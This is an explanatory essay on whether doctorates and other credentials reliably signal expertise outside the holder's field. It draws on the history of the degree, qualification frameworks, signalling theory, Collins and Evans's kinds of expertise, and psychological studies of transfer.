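# Are specialists' credentials a reliable signal of expertise outside their field?

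## What does a doctorate certify?

A credential is a mark of training or standing, such as a doctorate, a licence, a professorship or a prize. People rely on credentials to decide whom to believe about things they cannot check themselves. This is easy to defend when the holder is speaking about their own subject. But credentialed people also speak about other subjects under the same title, as when physicians comment on politics or physicists on economics. How much a listener can infer from the title in such cases is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, and for psychology, which can test how people with and without the title perform. The doctorate is a good credential to start with because universities award it for specialised work and official bodies publish what it should certify.

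A *field* is a set of questions and the evidence and skills needed to answer them, and it is often much narrower than a university discipline. *Expertise* is having enough of that evidence and skill to answer the field's questions reliably. There are different kinds of expertise, since some people can discuss a field fluently without being able to do its work. The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson, in the introductory essay *Expertise*, also links being an expert to competence in a specific domain, and adds that experts can lose this competence if they stop studying and practising. Expertise therefore depends on the time as well as the field.

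A *specialist* is a person with expertise in the field a question belongs to. A *layperson* is anyone without that expertise, whatever they know about other things. A Nobel laureate in chemistry is therefore a layperson about monetary policy. These definitions leave open the disputed question of whether the laureate would still do better than other laypeople.

### From a licence to teach to a research degree

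*Doctor* is Latin for teacher, and the medieval doctorate was a licence to teach. The Church controlled it at first and required applicants to take a test, swear an oath of allegiance and pay a fee. In 1213 the pope gave the University of Paris the right to grant the licence, which became a licence to teach anywhere. *The doctorate* (Carvalho and Cardoso, 2023) traces the degree from those beginnings to the founding of Humboldt's University of Berlin, and describes it as a "living body" that adapts to the university of each period.

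*On the Ironic Specimen of the Doctor of Philosophy* (Clark, 1992) traces the Doctor of Philosophy, or PhD, to the German lands of the early modern era, where the older faculties of theology, law and medicine opposed it. Saxony refused to recognise the new doctor and kept the Master of Arts as its highest degree in the arts and sciences. Austria accepted the new doctor based on a good dossier and a civil service examination. Prussia required a dissertation, an original "work of research". The German research degree later spread abroad. Yale awarded the first American PhD in 1861, and British universities adopted the degree from 1917. "Philosophy" in the title kept its old, broad sense of learning in general, which is why chemists also hold the degree.

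The Prussian choice to base the doctorate on a dissertation still affects what the degree certifies. A dissertation shows what a candidate did with one topic, whereas an examination can test knowledge of many. The modern doctorate descends from the dissertation, so it is strong evidence of expertise in a small area, although the title sounds very broad.

By the start of the twentieth century, colleges were already treating a doctorate as a qualification to teach outside its subject. *The PhD Octopus* (1903), an essay by the philosopher William James for the Harvard Monthly, describes a brilliant philosophy student whom another college had appointed to teach English literature. When the governors discovered that he had no PhD, they told him to get one from Harvard or lose the post. It was already spring, so he put literature aside and wrote a thesis in metaphysics. Nobody at the college seems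 to have questioned the thesis's relevance to teaching English. James thought this was because presidents and trustees had come to treat the degree as "a mere advertising resource".

### What examiners have to attest

Most countries now set out in writing what a doctorate stands for. In the United Kingdom, the Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA) does this in *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree-Awarding Bodies* (2024), which places the doctorate at level 8, the highest level in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most of Europe uses the "Dublin descriptors", which an informal group of officials and quality agencies from several countries drew up and published as the Joint Quality Initiative's *Shared ‘Dublin’ descriptors* (2004). EHEA's *Third Cycle* explains that the Bologna Process, the agreement that aligned European degrees, uses these descriptors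 to describe the doctorate.

| Subject of the clause | UK level 8 | Dublin descriptors | Field or general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Original research that extends the forefront of the discipline | Original research that extends the frontier of knowledge | Field |
| Command of a subject | A substantial body of knowledge at the forefront of a discipline or area of practice | Systematic understanding of a field of study | Field |
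| Methods | Detailed understanding of applicable research techniques | Mastery of the research methods associated with the field | Mostly field |
| Running a project | A "general ability" to design and carry out a project at the forefront of the discipline | Ability to conceive, design, implement and adapt substantial research | Partly general |
| Judgement | Informed judgements on complex issues "in specialist fields" | Critical analysis, evaluation and synthesis of new and complex ideas | Field in the UK, general in Dublin |
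| Communication | Explaining ideas to specialists and non-specialists | Explaining "their areas of expertise" to peers and society | Mostly field |
| Conduct at work | Transferable skills for jobs that need initiative in unpredictable situations | Promoting technological, social or cultural advancement | General |

Most of the wording concerns the specialist field. Even the UK's "general ability" is an ability to run projects at the forefront of the discipline. The clauses on judgement are the most relevant to other subjects, and they are narrower for the doctorate than for the master's degree. QAA expects holders of a master's degree to deal with complex issues and judge soundly on incomplete data, with no limit of subject, but the matching clause for the doctorate adds "in specialist fields". The Joint Quality Initiative likewise asks master's graduates to solve problems in unfamiliar settings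 and in multidisciplinary contexts related to their field, and has no such clause for doctoral graduates. Perhaps the drafters assumed that doctoral graduates keep whatever abilities master's graduates have, but what the doctorate adds is still mostly depth.

Some official texts describe a doctorate more broadly. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Outcomes for Doctoral Degree according to the Higher Education Ordinance*, Swedish candidates must show familiarity with "scientific methodology in general" as well as with the methods of their own field, and must be able to review and assess new and complex issues independently. The European level 8 descriptor, which the Turkish qualifications authority MYK reproduces, includes knowledge "at the interface between fields". Neither standard includes sound judgement in a field the holder has never studied.

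Examiners do not have to check the most general claims in QAA's descriptor. Candidates must demonstrate only the first four items in the table to earn the degree. The remaining, more general items describe what a "typical" holder will be able to do, and QAA intends them for conversations with employers.

QAA's *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) describes how doctorates are examined. Two or three examiners, chosen for their expertise in the field and interest in the topic, read the thesis and then question the candidate in person. At least one comes from outside the university. The examiners look for original work of publishable quality in that subject, and they check that the candidate wrote the thesis and understands the research. The oral examination shows how candidates respond to arguments on the spot, which is a fairly general skill, though the arguments are about their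 own work. Universities also offer doctoral candidates training in communication, teamwork and career management, but most leave it optional. Candidates pass or fail without a grade, and few fail outright. Someone who sees the title therefore cannot tell an outstanding thesis from one that passed only after a year of corrections.

Doctorate holders may still have general abilities. QAA holds that all of them should be able to sift and evaluate knowledge from many sources and think critically about problems. The UK Council for Graduate Education's *About Postgraduate Research* goes further and calls them "highly intelligent, highly skilled and extremely versatile". That may be true, but the Council represents the universities that award the degree, and the examination doesn't test versatility.

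### Research doctorates and professional doctorates

"Doctor" also covers people who never wrote a thesis. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs a yearly survey of new research doctorates. It counts a degree as a research doctorate only if it requires a dissertation or equivalent project, prepares students to make original contributions to a field, and is not mainly meant for practicing a profession. In 2024, 98.5% of the research doctorates it counted were PhDs. In its glossary, NCSES distinguishes research doctorates from professional doctorates, such as the MD for physicians, the DDS for dentists, the JD for lawyers and the PsyD for psychologists.

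British usage differs and can easily mislead. In Britain, the first degree in medicine is called a bachelor's but is normally at master's level, and QAA notes that the physician's "Dr" is a historical abbreviation that does not indicate a doctoral qualification. A British "professional doctorate", such as the Doctor of Education, is a research degree with taught courses added, and the British MD is also a research degree.

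A physician's title certifies broad practical knowledge and supervised work with patients, while a PhD certifies one long piece of research. A physician and a laboratory biologist who comment on the statistics of an epidemic may both be outside their field, but their training differs in ways that people can't tell from the title "Dr" alone.

### Selection and training

A *signal* is an observable fact that changes how likely it is that a person has a quality we cannot see directly. A doctorate can be a signal in two ways. People who already had the quality may be more likely to get in and to finish, or the years of study may have produced it. Economists call the second explanation human capital. David Autor (2016) discusses both explanations in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note for MIT students.

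The classic model of selection comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In this model, workers who know their own productivity better than an employer does can signal it by getting an education (Econlib, *Michael Spence*).

Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Workers can acquire any amount of education *y*, which costs the less productive group *y* in money, time and effort, and the more productive group *y*/2. Education does not make anyone better at the job. The employer pays 2 to workers with at least a threshold amount *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

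- The less productive workers stay away if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means a threshold above 1.
- The more productive workers get the education if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means a threshold below 2.

If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive worker who met it would keep 0.5 after costs, so they do better taking the wage of 1 without studying. A more productive worker would keep 1.25, so they study. The employer's belief that educated workers are worth more is therefore correct, even though the workers learned nothing useful by studying.

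Education signals a quality only if it is easier to complete for people who have that quality, so, as Spence pointed out, it may work as a signal for some jobs and not for others. A doctorate in chemistry is easier for people who are good at chemistry and patient in a laboratory. It may or may not also be easier for people with sound judgement about foreign policy, and nothing in Spence's model guarantees that it is.

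Spence also found that a requirement can persist even when the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose the two groups of workers are equal in size, and the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everybody then gets the 0.4 units, since even the less productive workers net 1.1, more than the 1 they would get otherwise. The employer can't tell the workers apart by their education, but has no reason to drop the rule. James's colleges, with their maxim of "No instructor who is not a Doctor", may have been in a similar position.

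Inside the holder's field, it hardly matters which account is right, because the examiners have checked the knowledge itself. Outside the field, the two accounts make different predictions. If the doctorate selects for general abilities such as reasoning or persistence, holders had those abilities before they enrolled and should carry them to any unfamiliar subject, however far from their own. On a question about housing policy, a doctorate in history should be about as informative as an equally demanding one in physics. Holders should also have no advantage over equally able people who never applied.

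If the advantage instead comes from training, it should grow over the course of the degree and depend on what the person learned. A statistician should do well at judging a drug trial, where the same methods apply, but the doctorate should help little with reading a treaty. Where the training does apply, people with the degree should do better than equally able people without it.

The two accounts can both be true, and Spence allowed that education may make people more productive as well as provide information about them. Selection can also be narrow: if people finish doctorates mainly because one subject absorbs them, finishing shows little beyond their interest in that subject. Since few British candidates fail at the end, most selection there must happen earlier, through admission, progress reviews and dropping out.

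### Reliable compared with whom?

How reliable a credential is outside its field depends on whom the listener would otherwise ask. When a physicist gives an opinion on the safety of a vaccine, the alternative might be a neighbour, an immunologist, or a patient with no degree who has spent two years reading the trials.

The neighbour stands for laypeople in general and is easy to outperform. Some general ability, or some training in reading graphs, might be enough to put the physicist ahead. A credential that indicates this advantage is informative, but its holder may still be wrong most of the time.

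Comparing the physicist with the immunologist is a much harder test. The physicist's opinion must be good enough to replace a specialist's, or to count against it when the two disagree. A physicist could easily judge better than the neighbour and far worse than the immunologist, and much confusion comes from treating success in the first comparison as success in the second. The immunologist's advantage also depends on there being something to know. Watson observes that a domain with no knowledge or well-justified belief has no experts, whatever titles people hold.

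The patient, self-taught through two years of reading, is a harder case. Clearer Thinking's *Understanding the difference between credentialists and non-credentialists* (2024), an article from a website on reasoning, asks readers to imagine a debate on healthy eating in which a self-taught person argues better than someone with a PhD in nutrition. Some readers will doubt that this could happen. Clearer Thinking replies that a credential's worth depends on its quality and its field. It counts for a great deal in microchip design and perhaps for much less in fields with weaker foundations. The PhD in this example was at least in nutrition. If it were in physics, only the self-taught person would have studied the subject at all. Unfortunately, a listener can see the physicist's title at a glance but has to hear the patient out before the two years of reading become apparent.

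## What kinds of expertise are there?

Explaining a subject and practising it are different abilities, and people often have one without the other. The ethicist Bruce Weinstein defined the two in 1993, and *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (Brownstein, 2018) applies his definitions to statisticians. An expert in the *epistemic* sense can offer strong justifications for a range of claims in a domain, while an expert in the *performative* sense can perform a skill well. Brownstein's examples are the physicist Stephen Hawking for the first and the sprinter Usain Bolt for the second. Physicians need both, because they have to know anatomy and also diagnose and treat people. Watson adds expertise in perceiving, as when a radiologist reads an X-ray or a distiller tastes a whiskey.

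Weinstein also defined an *expert opinion* as a claim that an expert makes within the domain of their expertise and backs with a strong justification. An astronomer's view of a vaccine is therefore not an expert opinion, even if it turns out to be right, and neither is an immunologist's unsupported assertion. Weinstein added that expertise in a domain need not cover all of it. Brownstein points out that statisticians specialise in areas such as genetics or survival analysis, so some of them could be outside their expertise on other questions in statistics.

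Performative expertise is usually easier to check, since people can watch the performance. But a physicist who comments on a disease is not treating patients, so listeners can judge only the claims and the reasons for them, and they may mistake fluency for justification.

Knowing many facts is not enough for epistemic expertise either. In *Pseudoexpertise*, Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues (2021) discuss an imaginary person who memorizes most of a field's findings but understands hardly any of them. Following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, they say that genuine experts can also work out new answers, or know where to find them, and know which questions their colleagues regard as settled and which are still open. A clever newcomer from another field may already have some skill at finding answers, but has to learn in the new field which of its questions are settled.

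### Competence and standing

Expertise of either kind is competence, which a person can have without anyone noticing. Standing consists in other people treating someone as an expert. *Experts*, again following Goldman, separates being an expert from having the reputation of one. Some scholars reject this and hold that people become experts when others give them that status. Fuhrer and colleagues object that if expertise were only recognition, an expert would differ from an impostor only in number of followers, and nobody could explain why it is bad to listen to the impostor. *Expertise and Cognition* similarly argues that, on that view, climate sceptics could claim the same authority as climate scientists.

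An expert's standing still matters, since experts cannot help people who don't trust them. But standing can mislead listeners because it carries over to other fields more easily than competence does. A chemist who starts to talk about trade policy still has an expert's standing but lacks competence in the subject. Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence, and the term relies on this difference.

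People who trespass in this way are not necessarily frauds. Fuhrer and colleagues reserve the word *pseudo-expert* for someone who meets four conditions:

- They want non-experts to grant them the status of an expert.
- They act the part by informing or advising the public.
- They are unable to do this properly, or unwilling to follow its norms, such as giving a fair account of the consensus.
- The field has genuine experts who would do it better.

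Fuhrer and colleagues' main example of a pseudo-expert is Stéphane Bourgoin, for decades a leading commentator on serial killers in the French media. He claimed to have trained with the FBI and interviewed 77 killers, but later confessed to having lied about his past. Fuhrer and colleagues do not count the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson as a pseudo-expert, even though he has given opinions on philosophy, because he does not claim to be an expert in it.

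Credentials help expose some pseudo-experts but help others succeed. Bourgoin had no diploma. The essayist Idriss Aberkane had a real PhD, but according to Fuhrer and colleagues, he presented a doctorate in management as one in neuroscience. Asking what the doctorate was in would have been enough to expose this, and an honest specialist from another field has no reason to avoid that question. Fuhrer and colleagues also count as a pseudo-expert the microbiologist Didier Raoult, who kept promoting hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 after ample evidence that it did not work. His credentials were genuine and close to the subject, so checking them would have reassured a listener.

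### Collins and Evans's classification

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a finer classification in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), which arranges knowledge of a specialist subject by how much *tacit knowledge* it involves. Tacit knowledge is what people learn through practice and from being around others, and cannot fully write down. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's summary of the book, lists five levels.

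The lowest three kinds of expertise need only the tacit knowledge that nearly everybody in a society has, such as how to speak and read its language. Beer-mat knowledge is an isolated fact that does not let anyone do anything. For example, knowing how a bishop moves does not make someone a chess player. Popular understanding, which people get from magazines and books for the general reader, gives a deeper sense of what findings mean, but it is adequate only for settled science. Primary-source knowledge comes from reading the technical literature.

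A person with a doctorate has spent years reading technical papers, so they can probably gain primary-source knowledge of a new subject faster than most people. Collins and Evans think this knowledge is much less useful than it feels. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber and a co-author published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space) that Weber believed he had detected years before. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) reports that when Collins asked physicists in the field about Weber's paper, he found that he was the only person who had read it. They had lost confidence in Weber and ignored it. To an outsider the paper looked like a possible Nobel-winning discovery, and twenty years later it still passed the automated screening of a large physics archive.

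*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) applies the same reasoning to parents who feared that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused their children's autism. The parents cared deeply and some had read a lot, but they had no contact with the researchers, so they could not tell which papers the researchers regarded as cranky or out of date. A physicist who read the same papers might have noticed a bad statistical method, but would have had the same difficulty, because reading alone would not have shown whose laboratory had a poor reputation.

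The two highest levels require the tacit knowledge that specialists have. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in a field's language and reasoning without the ability to do its work. People acquire it by talking with specialists over a long time. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) uses the example of riding a bicycle. Someone who cannot ride could spend enough time among cyclists to say everything a cyclist could say about riding, but they would still have to practise to ride. Collins and Evans think that managers of technical projects and reviewers of grant applications depend on interactional expertise.

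Neither level requires a certificate. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout contaminated the hill pastures of Cumbria in northern England. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, say that government scientists treated this as a problem about isotopes, soils and vegetation. It was also a problem about how to keep sheep on such land, and the scientists failed to use the local farmers' contributory expertise in doing so. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, call people like these farmers "experience-based experts" and regard the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms.

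Collins defines expertise by membership of a specialist group rather than by being right, so a trained astrologer is an expert in astrology. This definition suits a sociologist studying unresolved disputes, but it is less helpful to a listener who wants true answers, because a person could be fluent in the language of a field that has no reliable answers.

### The gravitational-wave tests

Collins tested his own interactional expertise. He had no physics degree, but he had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 and from the mid-1990s spent about ten years going to nearly all their meetings. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, a physicist in the field wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine other physicists in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could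 not tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

The test conditions favoured Collins. The organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the respondent's PhD, and edited out obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans are open about this. The test therefore shows that Collins could discuss the field's problems in words as a physicist would. He says that he could not do a calculation, help to build the apparatus or contribute to the physicists' papers.

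In 2015 he tried a more informative version with eight new questions and more groups of respondents. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum of 32. Two of the groups of markers gave the following average totals.

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
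| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists were highly qualified scientists answering questions about a neighboring field. One of them had attended seminars on gravitational waves for years and had reviewed papers on the subject. But as a group they averaged only 2.4 points per answer, where 2 meant "unconvincing", and barely beat the social scientists. A sociologist with no physics degree but long exposure to the field did much better than physicists with less exposure.

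This is direct but limited evidence that a credential in a neighbouring specialism can be a poor guide to expertise. The groups had two or three members each, and Collins both designed the exercise and took part. The social scientists in the bottom row already knew his research on gravitational waves, so they were better informed than most laypeople. The questions were about fine points of detectors and signals. On a broader question, such as whether gravitational waves exist, the astrophysicists might have been well ahead of anyone without a physics degree.

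The social scientists who were new to the subject (right-hand column) gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they could hardly distinguish specialists from anyone else.

Interactional expertise also goes out of date. On one question, about which sources of noise a detector avoids by being underground, Collins thought mainly of the changes in air density that wind causes, which had been the accepted answer about ten years before. Specialists had since concluded that minute ripples in the ground mattered more. He had missed the change, and at first he thought the physicists had got it wrong. When he marked the answers himself, he gave his own 28 points and the physicists' 23. A specialist who once worked closely with another field could easily make the same mistake, and would have no obvious way of noticing it.

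Scholars disagree about how much contact is enough. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) proposed counting anyone who can interact "interestingly and productively" with contributory experts. The concept is attractive because it can legitimise relevant knowledge held by people whom nobody would otherwise regard as experts, as the University of Waterloo's CoLab explains in *Interactional Expertise*. Collins and Evans reply that such a loose standard might admit the MMR parents. It would also admit a physicist who had had a few good conversations with immunologists. They would rather ask how long someone has spent among the specialists, and whether that person can identify credible papers without help.

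### Taking experience to another field

*Referred expertise* is experience gained in one field and applied to another. Collins and colleagues divide it by what the person brings. A high-energy physicist who takes charge of a gravitational-wave project may bring technical knowledge. To use it well, they must understand how it fits the new project, which takes at least interactional expertise in the new field. They may also bring a manager's knowledge of scientists, such as that people who champion a method tend to insist that it is simple and ready to use and that every rival will fail. Using this knowledge requires no technical grasp of the new field.

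Outsiders can also supply a service, as when a mathematician solves equations for a team of biologists without knowing what the equations are for. This works because the biologists take responsibility for fitting the solution into their work. The mathematician's credential is a reasonable signal that the solution is correct, but it gives little reason to think the biologists chose the right equations. A mathematician who announced the biological conclusion would be relying on a choice of equations they had not checked.

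Collins and Evans wrote in 2002 that, for technical decisions that affect the public, "the wider scientific community", meaning scientists outside the relevant specialism, "is indistinguishable from the citizenry in general". They also argued that scientists just outside a specialism tend to become certain before the specialists do, because they hear about disputes through journals and colleagues who leave out the doubts. But they were arguing about who should have a say in technical decisions, and they did not measure how often scientists are right outside their fields. The scores of 19 and 17 from the later test are consistent with their view but do not prove it.

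### Credentials, track record and experience

Laypeople cannot see tacit knowledge, so they have to judge expertise by outward signs. Collins and Evans compare credentials, track record and experience, and rank experience highest. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* summarises their reasons. Credentials exclude experts who have none, such as the sheep farmers. Track record excludes people who are new to public debate, including the farmers, and is of little use in new fields. The experience criterion includes the farmers, though it does not guarantee competence.

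The ranking also helps in judging specialists who have left their field, because their experience varies by topic while their doctorate does not. But it is difficult to know which field's experience is relevant. A reviewer for American Scientist complained that the book does not tell a juror or a patient which kinds of expertise are relevant to a given case, or how much interactional expertise would be enough. The Cumbrian case shows that this gap is serious, because even the scientists misjudged which fields they needed.

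Experience can also fail to produce skill. Watson notes that some physicians and nurses get worse as they gain experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argues that a quick professional judgement deserves trust if two conditions hold. The cues a person notices must be reliably linked to what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman was sceptical of expert intuition and Klein was impressed by it, but they found that they largely agreed. Chess meets both conditions, while picking individual shares and forecasting politics years ahead do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

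Political commentators can lack clear feedback on their forecasts. Fuhrer and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, cite a forecast that Europe's debt crisis "may be very close to going critical". No later event could clearly prove this wrong, so the forecaster could not learn much from the outcome. Someone might write such forecasts for thirty years, hold a professorship in the subject, and be no better at forecasting than at the start. The professorship would still be good evidence that they know the literature, but weak evidence that they forecast well, even within their own field.

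Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a specialist's intuition is also unlikely to be reliable in a new field, because it depends on cues learned in another environment. These conditions apply to quick judgements, though, so a specialist may still do well on an unfamiliar problem by working through the data slowly.

### A physicist, a nurse and a patient

Suppose three people talk about type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making enough insulin to control blood sugar. One is a physicist who has read twenty papers on it. The second is a nurse who has worked in a diabetes clinic for fifteen years. The third is a patient who has had the disease since childhood and has no medical training.

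The patient may well be the best person to ask how much insulin they should take before a long run. They have performative expertise in managing one body, and the conditions for good intuition are fairly favourable, because a glucose meter shows within hours whether a dose was right. The nurse is the better adviser for someone newly diagnosed, because the nurse has seen hundreds of patients and knows which mistakes are common and dangerous, while the patient's habits may not apply to someone else. The physicist can explain from the papers how insulin works, but has never had to choose a dose.

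The decision to accept a burdensome treatment depends partly on the patient's own life. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013) describes an argument by Majdik and Keith that patients are experts in weighing a treatment's risks and benefits against their own circumstances, however little they know about the illness. This expertise does not extend to what causes diabetes. Patients are in much the same position on that question as the MMR parents, unless the patients have also spent years talking with researchers.

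Suppose a trial reports that a new drug protects the kidneys of people with diabetes. None of the three runs drug trials, so none has contributory expertise. The nurse may have some interactional expertise from years of talking with the clinic's specialists, and may know what they think of the research group behind the trial. The nurse's intuition is less useful here than it is about low blood sugar, because kidney damage takes years to develop and the clinic may never learn what would have happened without the drug. The physicist has primary-source knowledge and might find an error in the analysis that the other two would miss. If a kidney specialist then confirmed the error, the physicist would have made a contribution. But without a specialist's help, the physicist could not easily tell whether the error changed the result or whether specialists had already corrected for it.

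## Which skills of research training carry over to other subjects?

A physicist who finds a statistical error in a drug trial is applying something learned in physics to a medical question. Psychologists call this *transfer*, the use in one setting of something learned in another. Transfer is *near* when the settings are alike, as when a mechanic repairs the engine of a new car model, and *far* when they are not, as when a chess player uses the game's principles to plan a business. Specialists who comment on another field usually depend on fairly far transfer. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) counts both evidence and skills as expertise, but only the skills have much chance of carrying over.

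Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the slow progress on comparisons of "apples and oranges". One experimenter might test whether students can reuse a formula a week later in the same classroom, while another tests whether adults use a principle from school at work, and both would call the result "transfer". Barnett and Ceci therefore separate nine ways cases of transfer can differ. The first three in the table concern what people transfer, and the other six where and when. The table's example is a biologist who learned in graduate school to distrust small samples and, ten years later, discusses a trial of a school reading programme on the radio.

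| Dimension | Question | The biologist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Is it a fixed procedure or a general principle? | A general principle |
| Performance change | Should people become faster, more accurate, or different in their approach? | The biologist should ask how many schools took part |
| Memory demands | Does someone say which skill to use? | No, the biologist has to think of it |
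| Knowledge domain | How far apart are the subjects? | Biology and education |
| Physical context | Does the place change? | From a laboratory to a studio |
| Temporal context | How much time has passed? | Ten years |
| Functional context | Does the purpose change? | From research to public comment |
| Social context | Who else is involved? | An interviewer instead of colleagues |
| Modality | Does the form of the task change? | From written data to conversation |

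Nearly everything changes at once for a biologist who discusses another subject on the radio. Experiments on transfer usually change less, so someone who does well in one might still do badly on the radio. Barnett and Ceci conclude that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that researchers have not tested other important conditions. They also think it is a mistake to look for a single number to measure far transfer.

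### Noticing that old knowledge applies

Thinking of the right skill without a prompt can be harder than using it. Gick and Holyoak (1980) showed this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot operate on. High-intensity rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through on the way. Low-intensity rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up there.

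Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined and will explode under a large force, so the general divides the army into small groups that converge on the fortress by different roads at the same time. In one experiment, students were told that the story might give them a hint for the tumour problem, and 76% then thought of converging rays, compared with 8% of students who had read no story. When the general in the story divided the army for a parade instead of an attack, 49% thought of converging rays, so a looser analogy still helped, but less.

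In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant stories, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 students who received a hint to use the stories solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who received no hint. Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of those three had used the fortress story. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. Among students who had memorised only the fortress story, 41% solved the problem without a hint. Across this and later work, Pedone (2001) puts the solution rate at about 10% with no story and about 30% with a dissimilar story but no hint, with roughly another 50% solving the problem after a hint.

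Most of these students remembered the solution but failed to connect it with the new problem. A specialist working outside their field may have nobody to give them the hint. Perhaps someone who has used a principle for twenty years would notice its relevance sooner than a student who has read one story, but these experiments can't settle that, because the students hadn't practiced the solution for long.

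People can also transfer a solution that doesn't work for the new problem. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 other students to invent their own ways of capturing the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 later suggested spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading it out would not work, because the rays would still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The instructions let students include ideas they later rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.

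Having one solution in mind also seems to have discouraged students from looking for others. Those who had read about the attack on the fortress proposed an average of 1.2 treatments besides the converging rays, compared with 2.1 among students who had read nothing. Specialists who bring a favourite method to a new field may also consider fewer alternatives.

### What two years of graduate school change

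People have long hoped that studying one subject improves thinking about everything else. Nisbett, in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, quotes Plato's claim that even dull people become much quicker after training in arithmetic. Educators later made similar claims for logic and Latin. William James severely criticized this idea, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested it in the early twentieth century. He found, for example, that practice at crossing out letters did little to help people cross out parts of speech. He concluded that training the mind means developing "thousands of particular independent capacities".

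Later experiments with puzzles seemed to support Thorndike, although psychologists have disagreed about what these experiments found. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) cite Hayes and Simon's 1977 work on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, as evidence that solving one version does not help with another. Gick and Holyoak cite Hayes and Simon's 1977 work on the puzzle as evidence that it does help.

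Lehman and colleagues thought that Thorndike was right about some rules but wrong to extend his conclusion to all of them. The rules of formal logic do seem to transfer badly. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, B, 4 and 7. The task is to turn over only the cards needed to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. In one experiment, only about 20% of people found the answer, which is A and 7. About 60% solved a version with the same structure about permission to do something. A whole course in logic didn't help students with such puzzles, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did.

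Lehman and colleagues' explanation is that people already have rough rules about permissions, causes and samples from everyday life. Teaching can improve these rules more easily than it can add the rules of formal logic. Graduate students should therefore get better at whichever of these kinds of reasoning their subject uses.

Lehman and colleagues gave a reasoning test to students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They compared first-year students with third-year students, and they also retested some of the students two years later (77 in law, 87 in medicine, 24 in psychology and 18 in chemistry).

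The questions needed no specialist knowledge. One was why baseball's leading hitter typically has a batting average of about .450 after two weeks, even though nobody has ever finished a season that high. The best answer is that a high early average may be a fluke. Another question was about an unpopular police chief whom the mayor defended by pointing out that crime had fallen by 12%. The most damaging reply was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. A logic question was about which health forms an airport official must turn over to check that everyone entering the country has been inoculated against cholera.

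Over the two years, the psychology students improved dramatically on the statistical and methodological questions, and the medical students improved substantially. The law and chemistry students showed no significant improvement. On the logic questions, the law, medical and psychology students who took the test twice improved, but the chemistry students did not. These gains in logic are less certain because a comparison between separate groups of first- and third-year students showed no reliable gain in any field.

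Lehman and colleagues repeated part of the study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Students in the social branches of psychology, such as personality and clinical psychology, averaged 41% on the statistical and methodological questions in their first year and 64% in their third. Chemists went from 29% to 34%, a difference that could easily be chance. Students in the more biological and experimental branches of psychology went from 47% to 36%. There were only eight or nine of them in each year, so the fall may be due to chance, but they showed no sign of the gain seen in the social branches.

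The results probably reflect what the students practised. Social psychologists study everyday events and constantly have to consider who took part in a study and what else might explain the result. Medical students learn how often a test gives false positives, and that smokers are also likely to drink coffee, which makes the effects of the two habits hard to separate. Chemistry students were taught no statistics in their first two years, and most of the causes that chemists study always produce their effect. Lehman and colleagues do not consider this a defect in the teaching of chemistry.

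These results suggest that the advantage came more from training than from selection, since the gains came during the course and depended on the subject. But selection also played a part. The chemistry students who left the Michigan programme had entered with lower admission scores than those who stayed, and low scorers on the reasoning test were also more likely to leave. The chemists who finished would therefore have reasoned better, on average, than the whole group that started, even though chemistry hadn't taught them this kind of reasoning.

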